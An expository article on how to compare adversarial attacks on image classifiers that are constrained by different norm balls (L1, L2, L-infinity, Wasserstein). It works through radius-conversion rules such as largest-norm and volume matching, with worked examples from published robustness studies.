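# Comparing adversarial attacks constrained by different norm balls

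## Attacks, norm balls and the question of equal scale

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The model is usually an image classifier. An attacker alters some pixel values in a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, and the classifier then gives a different label, although a person would still see the same object. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

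In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give three reasons for people to attack their own models: security, testing for the worst case, and measuring how far machine learning still is from human ability. They illustrate the second reason with a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but a search aimed at failures may find it.

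An attacker without limits could replace the image with a different one, so an evaluation starts from a threat model, which defines the attacker's goal, knowledge and allowed actions. In most experiments that compare norm balls, the attacker wants any wrong label and knows everything about the model, while the set of allowed changes varies. Carlini and colleagues write the usual condition as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, D is a measure of distance and ε is the radius. All inputs within the radius form a ball around x. Changing D changes the units of ε, so success rates at the same numerical value of ε may not be comparable.

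### Three norms

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour images, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of differences between the altered image and the original. Three norms measure its size:

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|.
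- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²).
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max|δᵢ|.

For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The norm balls also differ in shape. An L-infinity ball is a box, so each coordinate can change by up to the full radius regardless of the others. An L1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes, which an attacker can concentrate on a few pixels or spread over thousands. The shape of the L2 ball is between these two.

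### Searching a ball and counting successes

The standard search procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original image or a random point in the ball, then repeats two steps. First, it computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixel values and takes a step that should raise the loss. Then it projects the result to the nearest point in the ball, measured by Euclidean distance. For L-infinity, the gradient step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and the projection clips each coordinate of the perturbation δ to between −ε and ε. For L2, the gradient step uses the gradient divided by its length, and the projection scales δ down to length ε if it is longer. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.

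A run that finds an adversarial example proves that one exists, but a failed run proves rather little because the search may have got stuck. Carlini and colleagues point out that the true worst case is usually intractable to compute. A measured success rate is therefore the share of inputs for which one search found an adversarial example within the norm ball, and the share for which one exists may be higher.

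*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates attacks that maximise the loss inside a fixed radius from attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Only a fixed-radius attack needs ε in advance, but the problem of scale remains for smallest-perturbation attacks because the distance each one finds is in the units of its own norm.

Two percentages summarise a fixed-radius attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly and goes on classifying correctly under attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of originally correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the model misclassify. When both use the same test set,

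ASR = 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy),

where clean accuracy is the model's accuracy without any attack.

The denominator of an attack's success rate is easy to overlook, and Carlini and colleagues note that papers vary on whether the original input must have been classified correctly. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) counts successes only among the images the network classified correctly, which for one network was 9,497 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) instead defines the rate as the percentage of adversarial examples whose predicted label differs from the true one.

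When a model has low clean accuracy, the attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on whether it is calculated over all test images or only those the model classified correctly before the attack. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from about 66% to 61%. The ASR is about 8% over the correctly classified images but 39% over all test images, and the model made most of those errors before the attack.

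### Distance as the cost of moving brightness

Wong and colleagues used that attack to propose a different kind of ball. Their distance treats brightness as a substance lying on the pixels and asks for the cheapest way to rearrange it from one image into the other. Moving an amount of brightness, or mass, costs the amount times the distance it travels. The authors first normalise both images so that their pixel values sum to one. The pixel Wasserstein distance between images x and z is then

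W(x, z) = min Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ, Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ and Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Here Πᵢⱼ is the mass moved from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit of mass between them, which in their experiments is the straight-line distance. The constraints require the mass leaving each pixel to equal its mass in the original image, and the mass arriving at each pixel to equal its mass in the new image. The minimum is over all transport plans Π that meet these constraints.

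Wong and colleagues use a picture of six pixels to explain how Wasserstein distance differs from L-infinity. Shifting the image one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance and a large one in L-infinity, while turning every pixel greyer is the reverse. We can check this numerically by changing a strip of three white pixels followed by three black ones, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), in two ways.

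| Change | New strip | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last white pixel moves one place right | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Every pixel turns greyer | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

The first change moves a third of the mass by one pixel, so its Wasserstein distance is 1/3. The second moves a fifth of the mass from the left half to the right half, three pixels on average, so its distance is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The moved pixel is five times as large a change as the greying in L-infinity distance, but only a little over half as large in Wasserstein distance. Of these two changes, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.4 contains only the moved pixel, and an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 contains only the greying. Neither ball lies inside the other, so an attack confined to one cannot produce some of the changes allowed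 in the other.

The normalisation hides changes in overall brightness, as Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) showed in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*. They divided every pixel value in a test set of handwritten digits by 30. After normalisation a dimmed image is identical to its original, so the distance between them is zero, yet a model trained to withstand Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed digits. Hu and colleagues therefore require the altered image to have the same total mass as the original, with pixel values still in the valid range. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) also define the distance only for images of equal mass, and set the budget as a proportion ε of that mass.

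Projection onto this ball is also harder than clipping or rescaling δ, because it requires solving an optimisation problem at every step of PGD. How well an attack solves that problem affects its success rate.

### Why 0.1 is not 0.1

An L-infinity radius limits how much the brightness of each value in an image can change. At a radius of 0.1, an attacker may change every value at once by up to a tenth of its range, or about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A Wasserstein radius limits the share of the image's mass that moves, multiplied by the distance it moves. At a radius of 0.1, an attacker may move a tenth of the mass by one pixel, a twentieth by two pixels, or a hundredth by ten.

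In a single-channel, mid-grey image of 32 × 32 pixels, where every value is 0.5, each pixel holds 1/1,024 of the mass. Moving all of one pixel's mass to an adjacent pixel uses about 0.001 of Wasserstein distance, so a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 allows 102 such moves. They turn 102 pixels black and 102 white, and leave 820 unchanged. Each altered pixel changes by 0.5, five times what an L-infinity radius of 0.1 permits.

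Darkening the left half of the same image by 0.1 and brightening the right half by 0.1 stays within the L-infinity ball. But it moves a tenth of the mass across 16 pixels, giving a Wasserstein distance of 1.6, which is sixteen times the Wasserstein radius. Whether 0.1 allows more in one measure than in the other therefore depends on the change.

The comparison also depends on image resolution. When the same scene is rendered at 64 × 64 pixels instead of 32 × 32, a shift of the same visible extent crosses twice as many pixels, so its Wasserstein distance doubles, while the L-infinity distance for a uniform darkening by 0.1 remains 0.1.

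Even two Wasserstein radii may be in different units. Hu and colleagues normalise each colour channel separately and add the three distances, whereas Wu and colleagues measure the budget against the mass of the whole image. If the three channels are alike and change alike, the first convention gives a number three times as large as the second. Hu and colleagues also list their radii multiplied by the number of pixels, so an entry of 100 for CIFAR-10 means a radius just under 0.1.

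Each of these balls surrounds a single image and limits how much that image can change. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) studies distributional Wasserstein balls, which surround a whole dataset and usually limit the average change across its samples, so some images may change a lot while others don't change at all.

### Four candidate rules

Researchers met the problem early. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, wanted to set their own L2-based training method beside methods trained for L-infinity, and remarked that direct comparison "is not immediate", because they first had to find a suitable L-infinity radius. Any such comparison needs an attack scale, some common quantity that it holds equal across the attacks. Four candidates are in use or suggest themselves:

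1. Equal largest change: set the second radius to the largest value that the second norm takes anywhere in the first ball, so that the second ball just encloses the first.
2. Equal volume: choose the radii so that the two balls fill the same amount of input space.
3. Equal damage: choose the radii at which the attacks bring a reference model down to the same accuracy.
4. Equal realised perturbation: run the attacks, measure what they returned in one common norm, and compare them at the same measured size.

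These rules can give very different radii for the same pair of balls, and the definition of a norm gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. The choice has to depend on the purpose of the comparison, which can differ between people who compare attacks.

Within one norm ball, the stronger of two attacks is the one that succeeds more often when both are run at the same radius on the same inputs. Across two different balls, the success rate depends on both how well the attack searches and how permissive its ball is. Setting the radii so that both attacks do equal damage makes their success rates equal in advance, which leaves only the radii, or the effect on some other model, to compare. This is less of a problem within a single norm. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) chose each L-infinity radius so that the best attack left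 roughly 50% accuracy, which still shows how far behind the weaker attacks are.

Finding out which of two models is more robust often requires no conversion between ball sizes. One can attack both models in the L-infinity ball, then both in the Wasserstein ball, and report two rankings. Claims that compare results across the two balls are harder to justify, for instance that a model resists Wasserstein attacks better than L-infinity attacks. Carlini and colleagues make a related point about defences. If a defence's designers claim robustness up to an L2 radius of 1.5, an adversarial example with an L-infinity size below 0.1 is useful to know about, but it does not break the claim unless it also satisfies the L2 limit.

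I expect success rates to be of little help in deciding which threat is more realistic, as would most people who have tried to use them this way.

A model's failure rate inside a ball doesn't indicate whether anyone would meet those changes outside a laboratory. The case for the Wasserstein ball rests instead on how images change in practice. Wu and colleagues observe that a slight translation or rotation of an image is usually small in Wasserstein distance but can be very large in an Lp norm (the family that includes L1, L2 and L-infinity). Hu and colleagues add that real distortions such as blurring rarely alter each pixel independently. Carlini and colleagues concede that Lp balls match real threats poorly, but defend them as well-defined test cases because a model that fails inside such a ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. In some tasks, the attacker doesn't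 need to keep changes small. Someone disguising a malicious program, for example, can change as much of it as they like, provided it still does its damage.

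## Matching radii by the largest change a ball allows

Largest-norm matching sets the second ball to be the enclosing ball of the first, meaning the smallest ball in the second norm that contains it. For example, a researcher who has run an L-infinity attack at radius 8/255 would compute the largest L2 norm of any perturbation in that ball and use it as the radius of the L2 attack.

This conversion has several advantages. It requires only the radius and, at most, the image. It doesn't depend on the choice of reference model or on how well an attack ran, so two laboratories will get the same number. A proof that no perturbation in the enclosing ball fools a model also covers the smaller ball inside it. When the enclosing ball is an L-infinity ball, its radius limits how much each pixel value can change, and therefore how visible the change can be at any one spot.

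The name "largest-norm matching" is easy to misunderstand, because "maximum norm" is also a standard name for L-infinity. Someone who proposes to match two attacks "by their maximum norm" may mean either that the largest single-pixel change should be the same in both balls or largest-norm matching as defined above. For an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the first reading gives an L2 radius of 0.031 and the second gives 1.74.

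### Between L-infinity, L2 and L1

Both of those numbers come from short derivations. In an L-infinity ball of radius r over d coordinates, each δᵢ² is at most r², so

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδᵢ²) ≤ √(d·r²) = r√d.

The two sides are equal at the corners of the box, where every coordinate changes by exactly r. Conversely, no coordinate can change by more than ρ in an L2 ball of radius ρ, because one square can't exceed the sum of all the squares. An attacker reaches that limit by putting the whole change on one coordinate. The conversion factor is therefore √d from L-infinity to L2, and 1 from L2 to L-infinity. With L1 in place of L2, the factors are d and 1.

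CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so √d is about 55, and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 becomes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Converting back gives an ℓ∞ radius of 1.74, which is larger than the whole pixel range. The round trip multiplies the radius by about 55.

The √d factor describes L-infinity attacks fairly well. Their gradient steps use only the sign of each gradient entry, so they tend to push most coordinates to the limit. A single full-sized step lands on a corner of the box unless some gradient entries are zero or some pixels hit the end of their range. The factor of 1 describes L2 attacks poorly, because they usually spread their length over many coordinates. For example, if a CIFAR-10 perturbation of length 1.74 changes every value by the same amount, each value changes by only 0.031.

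McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used the √d conversion in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, which studies neural networks as models of human vision. They fitted a linear readout from each network's internal features to brain-scan responses, then searched for small image changes that would shift the predicted response as much as possible. Their images have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388, and their L-infinity radius of 3/255 converts to an L2 radius of 4.56. They rounded this to "≈ 5" and used 5, which makes the L2 ball about 10% wider than an exact match.

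The results of the two attacks correlated at 0.97 across all models, subjects and brain regions, although the order of the models by sensitivity differed slightly. This is good evidence that the choice of norm hardly affected the conclusions about the models, but weak evidence for the radius conversion, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. For small perturbations, the predicted response shifts roughly in proportion to the radius, so halving the L2 radius would roughly halve every L2 result without changing the correlation.

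The argument from visible change supports largest-norm matching when it converts to L-infinity, because this limits the change at each pixel, but converting from L-infinity to L2 can remove that limit. McNeal and Ratan Murty report, from pilot data on an image discrimination task, that an L2 radius of 5 was below the threshold at which people detect the noise. This is plausible for noise spread over a picture. But the same ball allows eight black pixels to turn white, since that changes 24 values by 1 each and has length √24, or about 4.9. A viewer might well notice a white block on a dark background. On CIFAR-10, the matched radius of 1.74 is just enough to turn one black pixel white.

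### To and from Wasserstein distance

For a single-channel image of n × n pixels with total intensity S, and a distance of 1 between neighbouring pixels, as in the experiments of Wong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, a Wasserstein radius of ε limits the attacker's total transport (intensity moved times distance) to εS.

A pixel changes only when intensity enters or leaves it. Each unit that does so travels at least one pixel and uses at least 1 of the transport budget εS. No pixel can therefore change by more than εS, so the L-infinity ball of radius εS contains the Wasserstein ball. An attacker can reach this limit by moving εS from one pixel to its neighbour, provided the first pixel holds that much and the second has room for it.

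For the opposite conversion, start with an L-infinity ball of radius r. Darken every pixel in the left half of the image by r and brighten every pixel in the right half by r. This takes rn²/2 of intensity from left to right over an average of n/2 columns, so it costs

(rn²/2) × (n/2) = rn³/4.

No transport plan can have a smaller total, because the horizontal distance alone adds up to this amount. Dividing by S gives a Wasserstein distance of rn³/(4S). Some other pattern in the ball might give a larger distance, but less than three times as large, because at most rn²/2 of intensity can move and no two pixels are more than √2·n apart.

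A grey 32 × 32 channel in which every value is 0.47, close to the average in CIFAR-10, has S of about 481. With r = 8/255, there are two candidates for the matching Wasserstein radius:

- If the largest pixel change in the Wasserstein ball is to equal r, then ε = r/S, which is about 0.000065. The attacker can move about 7% of one pixel's intensity to the pixel beside it.
- If the Wasserstein ball is to contain the left-to-right change above, ε must be at least rn³/4S, which is about 0.53. The attacker can move more than half of the intensity in the entire image by one pixel.

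The second is 8,192 times the first, a factor of n³/4 for any r and S. The gap is much smaller for the other norms.

| Second ball, for one 32 × 32 channel and an L-infinity radius of 8/255 | Radius with the same largest pixel change | Radius that encloses the L-infinity ball | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.031 | 1.00 | 32 |
| L1 | 0.031 | 32.1 | 1,024 |
| Wasserstein | 0.000065 | at least 0.53 | at least 8,192 |

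The factors are n, n² and n³/4, so the disagreement grows with resolution and grows fastest for Wasserstein distance. For a 224 × 224 channel, the Wasserstein factor is about 2.8 million.

The Wasserstein conversion also depends on the image's brightness, unlike the conversions between L1, L2 and L-infinity. If the grey value is 0.1 instead of 0.47, the two radii rise to about 0.0003 and 2.5. If it is 0.9, they fall to about 0.00003 and 0.28. A test set of varied images therefore has no single matched radius. Stating the budget as an absolute amount of transport, instead of a proportion of S, removes the dependence on brightness. The two radii are then 0.031 and 257 for any grey 32 × 32 channel whose pixels have room to change by r, but they still differ by a factor of 8,192.

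The enclosing Wasserstein ball may not exist. Wu and colleagues allow only images of equal mass, so a perturbation that brightens every pixel by 8/255 lies outside their ball at any radius. In a colour image, each channel must keep its own total because intensity can't move between channels. The radius of 0.53 therefore applies only to L-infinity perturbations that preserve these totals. Wong and colleagues normalise images in a way that ignores overall brightness, so under their definition a large enough ball does contain every L-infinity perturbation.

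### What the conversion gives at published radii

For colour images, S depends on which of the earlier conventions a paper follows. Wu and colleagues count all three channels together. They move intensity only within a channel, but an attacker could use the whole budget in one channel. Hu and colleagues count each channel separately. Wong and colleagues do not specify whether they normalise each channel or the whole image. The table shows the largest change that a radius of 0.005 allows at a single pixel value, for a grey CIFAR-10 image with all values at 0.47.

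| Convention | Intensity that multiplies ε | Limit on one pixel value at ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: all channels together | 1,444 | 7.2 |
| Hu and colleagues: each channel separately | 481 | 2.4 |
| Wong and colleagues: either is possible | 481 or 1,444 | 2.4 or 7.2 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so every limit in the last column is larger than any possible change to a pixel. Even the smallest radius that Wu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, 0.001, gives a limit of 1.4. They used the same radii on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, where 0.005 gives a limit of about 350 at the same grey value. An L-infinity ball matched to any of these limits contains every possible image. An exact attack could replace the input with a picture of something else, and it would succeed 100% of the time against any model that doesn't give every image the same label.

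Actual attacks also produce the large pixel changes that the arithmetic allows. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues ran their exact attack at a radius of 0.5 without enforcing the pixel range, and found a pixel with a value of 4.1. In one image, about 16% of the intensity was above the permitted maximum. They then added a projection step that brings all pixels back into range while respecting the transport budget. Clipping, the usual method for other norms, would lose intensity and leave the Wasserstein distance undefined.

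Wong and colleagues met the same problem when considering defences. Many methods for proving that a model is robust start by giving each pixel an interval of possible values, then pass those intervals through the network. The intervals form a box around the ball, so these methods begin with a largest-norm conversion. Wong and colleagues note that a transport plan within a small radius can take an individual pixel to its minimum or maximum, which makes the intervals "vacuous". In the grey colour image above, under the convention that counts all channels together, this happens once ε reaches about 0.0004, which is enough to move the 0.53 of intensity needed to make one value fully bright. At smaller radii the intervals still exclude some values, but published attacks don't use radii that small.

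The conversion is based on one coordinate and doesn't account for how many others can change with it. At ε = 0.005, the budget of 7.2 is enough to turn 13 of the image's 3,072 values fully bright, if the intensity comes from adjacent pixels. The matched L-infinity ball allows all 3,072 to change by any amount. The actual perturbations can be even milder. In ten CIFAR-10 examples that Wong and colleagues display, the largest total change at any pixel, over all three channels, is 0.165.

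Starting from L-infinity is no more helpful. With all three channels counted together, an L-infinity radius of 8/255 corresponds to a Wasserstein radius of about 0.00002 if both balls must allow the same largest pixel change, or at least 0.53 if the Wasserstein ball must enclose the L-infinity ball. The first is 1/46 of the smallest radius in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wu and colleagues, which leaves an attack almost no room to change the image. The second is more than a hundred times their largest radius, at which their strongest attack had already reduced a standard network's accuracy from 94.8% to 3.4%, so an attack's success rate would be close to 100%.

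Wong and colleagues show the two kinds of attack side by side on an MNIST digit, with a Wasserstein radius of 0.4 and an L-infinity radius of 0.3, to illustrate how the perturbations differ in appearance. They don't present the radii as equivalent, and the two are far from matched by largest pixel change. An average MNIST digit has a total intensity of about 100, so a Wasserstein radius of 0.4 allows 40 units of transport. Limiting the largest pixel change to 0.3 would require a Wasserstein radius near 0.003.

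### A ranking fixed before the experiment

Even when the matched radii are a sensible size, comparing success rates is a problem if one ball encloses the other. Suppose ball A lies inside ball B, and call an attack exact if it finds an adversarial example whenever the ball contains one. Any perturbation in A that fools the model is also in B, so whenever the exact attack on A succeeds, the exact attack on B succeeds for the same input. For any model, the attack success rate (ASR) of the exact attack is therefore at least as high in B as in A.

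The choice of starting ball determines which attack must do at least as well as the other, because the converted ball encloses the starting ball. On CIFAR-10, converting an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 to L2 gives a radius of 1.74, so the L2 attack must do at least as well. Converting an L2 ball of radius 0.031 to L-infinity leaves the radius at 0.031, so the L-infinity attack must do at least as well, even though the L-infinity ball is the same in both comparisons. For Wasserstein attacks, the ranking is certain when the L-infinity ball encloses the Wasserstein ball. When the Wasserstein ball encloses the L-infinity ball, the ranking holds only against L-infinity perturbations that preserve each channel's total, for the reason given above.

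An experiment can still measure the size of the gap. Let g be the gradient of a model's output with respect to the pixels. For a small L2 radius ρ, McNeal and Ratan Murty show that the largest change in the output is about ρ‖g‖₂, and the same reasoning gives r‖g‖₁ for an L-infinity radius r. At matched radii, with ρ = r√d, the L2 attack is stronger by a factor of

√d·‖g‖₂ / ‖g‖₁.

This ratio is never below 1, and equals 1 only if all gradient entries have the same magnitude. If the entries follow a normal distribution around zero, it is about 1.25. If 1% of the entries have equal magnitude and the rest are zero, it is 10. The gap therefore reflects how concentrated the model's sensitivity is, which may be useful to know, but it doesn't show that one kind of attack searches better than the other.

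Real attacks are not exact, so an experiment with nested balls can show higher accuracy under attack in the larger ball than in the smaller one. When this happens, the attack in the larger ball has missed adversarial examples that the other attack found. Wu and colleagues report a case within a single norm, where their exact projection left 30.3% accuracy at a radius of 0.001, while the older approximate projection left 65.6% at 0.005. Such a reversal is useful as a test of the attack, but it is not evidence that the smaller ball is a greater threat.

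Even a perfect search can fail in the larger ball after succeeding in the smaller one. PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label, and a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. With ten labels, for example, the highest loss in the smaller ball might occur where the true label has a probability of 0.45 and one other label has 0.55, so the model is wrong and the loss is 0.80. The larger ball might contain a point where the true label has 0.20 and each of the other nine has about 0.09. The loss there is 1.61, but the model is right, so a perfect maximiser would return this point and fail. Checking whether the model misclassifies any intermediate image can reduce this problem. For any nested pair, it can be fixed by counting every success in the smaller ball as a success in the larger one, since the larger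 ball also allows that perturbation.

Researchers who train models against several norms at once deliberately avoid nested balls. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) point out that if one ball contains another, robustness in both is just robustness in the larger. For neither the L1 ball nor the L-infinity ball to contain the other, the L1 radius must lie strictly between ε∞ and d·ε∞, where ε∞ is the L-infinity radius. These limits are the two radii given by largest-norm conversion. The radii they use are well below those at which one ball would enclose the other.

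| Dataset and L-infinity radius | Second norm | Radius that Croce and Hein use | Radius that encloses the L-infinity ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | L2 | 0.5 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | L1 | 12 | 96.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | L2 | 2 | 6.09 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | L1 | 255 | 2,361 |

With this choice of radii, their CIFAR-10 results show that which attack did more damage depended on how the model had been trained. They trained one group of networks to withstand L-infinity attacks and another to withstand L1 attacks. Against the first group, the L-infinity attack left 48.1% accuracy and the L1 attack left 6.3%. Against the second, the L-infinity attack left 22.1% and the L1 attack left 59.5%. Given clean accuracies of 84.0% and 85.9%, the ASRs of the L-infinity and L1 attacks were 43% and 93% in the first group, and 74% and 31% in the second. If the L1 radius had been 96.4, exact L1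 attacks could not have done less damage than exact L-infinity attacks in the second group, and the comparison would have hidden a large difference between the models.

### How far containment predicts robustness

Containment is still a sound basis for guarantees, so it is reasonable to ask how tight those guarantees are. Croce and Hein looked at a model that is robust in both an L1 ball of radius 12 and an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, and asked what L2 robustness follows. If the only thing known is that no perturbation in the union of the two balls fools the model, the guarantee extends to the largest L2 ball that fits inside the union. Its radius is at most

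√(ε∞² + ε₁²/(d − 1)) = 0.2188,

where ε₁ is the L1 radius. This is less than half of the usual L2 radius of 0.5.

A better guarantee exists for an affine classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. The perturbations that fool such a classifier all lie on one side of a flat surface. If neither ball touches that surface, both balls lie on the other side of it, and so does every straight line segment joining a point in one to a point in the other. These segments make up the convex hull of the two balls, so the classifier is robust throughout the hull. For these radii, Croce and Hein give the radius of the largest L2 ball in the hull as about 0.6178, though their formula comes to 0.614. Both values are about 2.8 times the radius from the union.

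Modern image classifiers aren't affine, but many are piecewise affine, made up of a very large number of flat pieces. Croce and Hein conjectured that the hull would approximately predict the L2 robustness of these classifiers, and designed an experiment in which the hull and the union give different predictions. They took a network that already resisted L-infinity attacks and trained it for three more passes through the CIFAR-10 data, using either L1 or L-infinity attacks on each batch. They repeated this with several pairs of radii that had the same product, ranging from an L-infinity radius of 16/255 and an L1 radius of 6 to an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 24. The hull predicts an L2 radius of about 0.62 for every pair, while the union's prediction varies from 0.13 to 0.44.

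The curves of L2 accuracy against radius were similar for all pairs. L2 robustness followed the convex hull, and the small differences between curves went with differences in clean accuracy. Consistent with this, networks trained from scratch in the same paper on only L1 and L-infinity attacks kept 66.4% accuracy against L2 attacks at a radius of 0.5, compared with 68.7% for networks trained directly on L2 attacks. Robustness within the union of the two training balls would not by itself guarantee L2 robustness at that radius.

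The experiment with varied radii tested one architecture on one dataset and measured robustness with attacks rather than proofs, so the hull remains a rule of thumb for neural networks. Its results are consistent with containment, since a model that is robust out to 0.6 is also robust out to 0.2. But they are a reason not to treat a contained radius as a prediction, because two pairs of L1 and L-infinity balls can have very different unions and still give a model nearly the same L2 robustness.

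The gap looks far wider for Wasserstein balls. The CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy Wong and colleagues reduced from about 66% to 61% came with a proof of robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 2/255. For a grey image at 0.47, that proof covers a Wasserstein radius of (2/255)/S, which is about 0.000016 or 0.000005 depending on how S counts the channels. Their attack used a radius of 0.1, at least 6,000 times as large. Some of the network's resilience may come from the approximate projection in that attack, which Wu and colleagues later found to be weak on other networks. A stronger attack would probably find more errors at 0.1, but it could not find any inside the radius that the proof covers.

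## Matching radii by volume

Largest-norm matching always leaves one ball inside the other. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) objected that this is unfair whichever ball is larger. If the L2 ball encloses the L-infinity ball, it contains vastly more images, and some of them will typically cause problems that the L-infinity ball avoids. The same objection applies in reverse if the L2 ball is inside. They proposed giving both balls the same volume.

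Fawzi and colleagues asked which norm better describes changes that leave an image's true class intact. Their main example is an argument by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow about handwritten digits. An L2 ball of radius 3.96 can contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7, so a change within it can turn one digit into another. Goodfellow divided 3.96 by √784 = 28 to get an L-infinity radius of 0.1414, argued that this ball excludes such changes, and concluded that L-infinity is the better norm. Fawzi and colleagues replied that this L-infinity ball is a tiny part of the L2 ball, so the result was unsurprising. When the two balls have equal volume, the L-infinity radius is about 0.3, which lets each pixel change about twice as much. The group still thought L-infinity was probably the better choice for these digits, because the pixels are nearly all black or white.

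A toy task from Fawzi and colleagues points the other way. It involves telling a basketball from a soccer ball in drawings where every pixel differs by less than 0.11 from one image to another. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.11 around the basketball therefore contains the soccer ball, and also a drawing of an umbrella. The L2 ball of equal volume excludes both. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that no norm is best for every application. They set the L2 radius for their own measurements without using volume, as a tenth of the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class.

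### The conversion

An L-infinity ball of radius r in d coordinates is a cube with sides of 2r, so its volume is (2r)^d. An L2 ball of radius ρ has volume π^(d/2)·ρ^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers. Setting the two equal and taking the d-th root gives

ρ = (2/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) · r.

For large d, Stirling's approximation to the factorial turns Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) into roughly √(d/2e), and so

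ρ ≈ r√(2d/πe) ≈ 0.484·r√d.

The matched L2 radius is therefore a little under half the enclosing radius, r√d. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity radius of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of 0.84, compared with 1.74 under largest-norm matching. An L1 ball of radius ρ has volume (2ρ)^d/d!, so the matched L1 radius is about rd/e, or 35.5 on CIFAR-10. The radii that Croce and Hein used in their 2022 experiments, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, are smaller than either rule gives.

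In d dimensions, a ball's volume grows with the d-th power of its radius, so increasing the radius of a 784-dimensional ball by 1% multiplies its volume by about 2,400. Matching the volumes only to within a factor of a thousand therefore changes the matched radius by less than 1%. But if the radius is off by 15%, the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Published versions

MNIST digits have 28 × 28 = 784 coordinates. The table gives the L2 radius that each rule pairs with an L-infinity radius of 1, and the resulting ratio of volumes. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) used the second of the published rules, and *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) used the third.

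| Rule for 784 coordinates | L2 radius | Volume of L2 ball ÷ volume of L-infinity ball |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | 13.62 | 1 |
| Fawzi and colleagues, √(2d/πe) | 13.55 | about 1/50 |
| Wong and colleagues (2018), √(d/π) | 15.80 | over 10⁵⁰ |
| Kopetzki and colleagues | 21.39 | over 10¹⁵³ |
| Enclosing ball, √d | 28 | over 10²⁴⁵ |

The 2018 rule is the Stirling version with 2 in place of e, which makes the radius about 16% too large. Wong and colleagues describe it as an overapproximation within a constant factor, which is true of the radius but not of the volume. The rule converted their MNIST radius of 0.1 to 1.58, whereas matching the volumes exactly gives 1.36. They also compared 1.58 with the distances between digits in the dataset, which are all at least 3.24, so balls of this radius around the digits don't quite touch.

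Their CIFAR-10 radius has a second problem. For an L-infinity radius of 2/255 they give an L2 radius of 36/255, and their rule produces that number only with d = 1,024:

√(1,024/π) × 2/255 = 36.1/255.

That is the number of pixels, but d should be the number of colour values, which is 3,072. With this value, the rule gives a radius of 62.5/255, while exactly equal volumes require 53.7/255. The published radius is therefore about a third too small, although the same rule made the MNIST radius too large.

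Kopetzki and colleagues studied classifiers that output an estimate of their own uncertainty, and used the conversion to explain their choice of L2 radii. Their formula is

ρ = Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) · √π · r.

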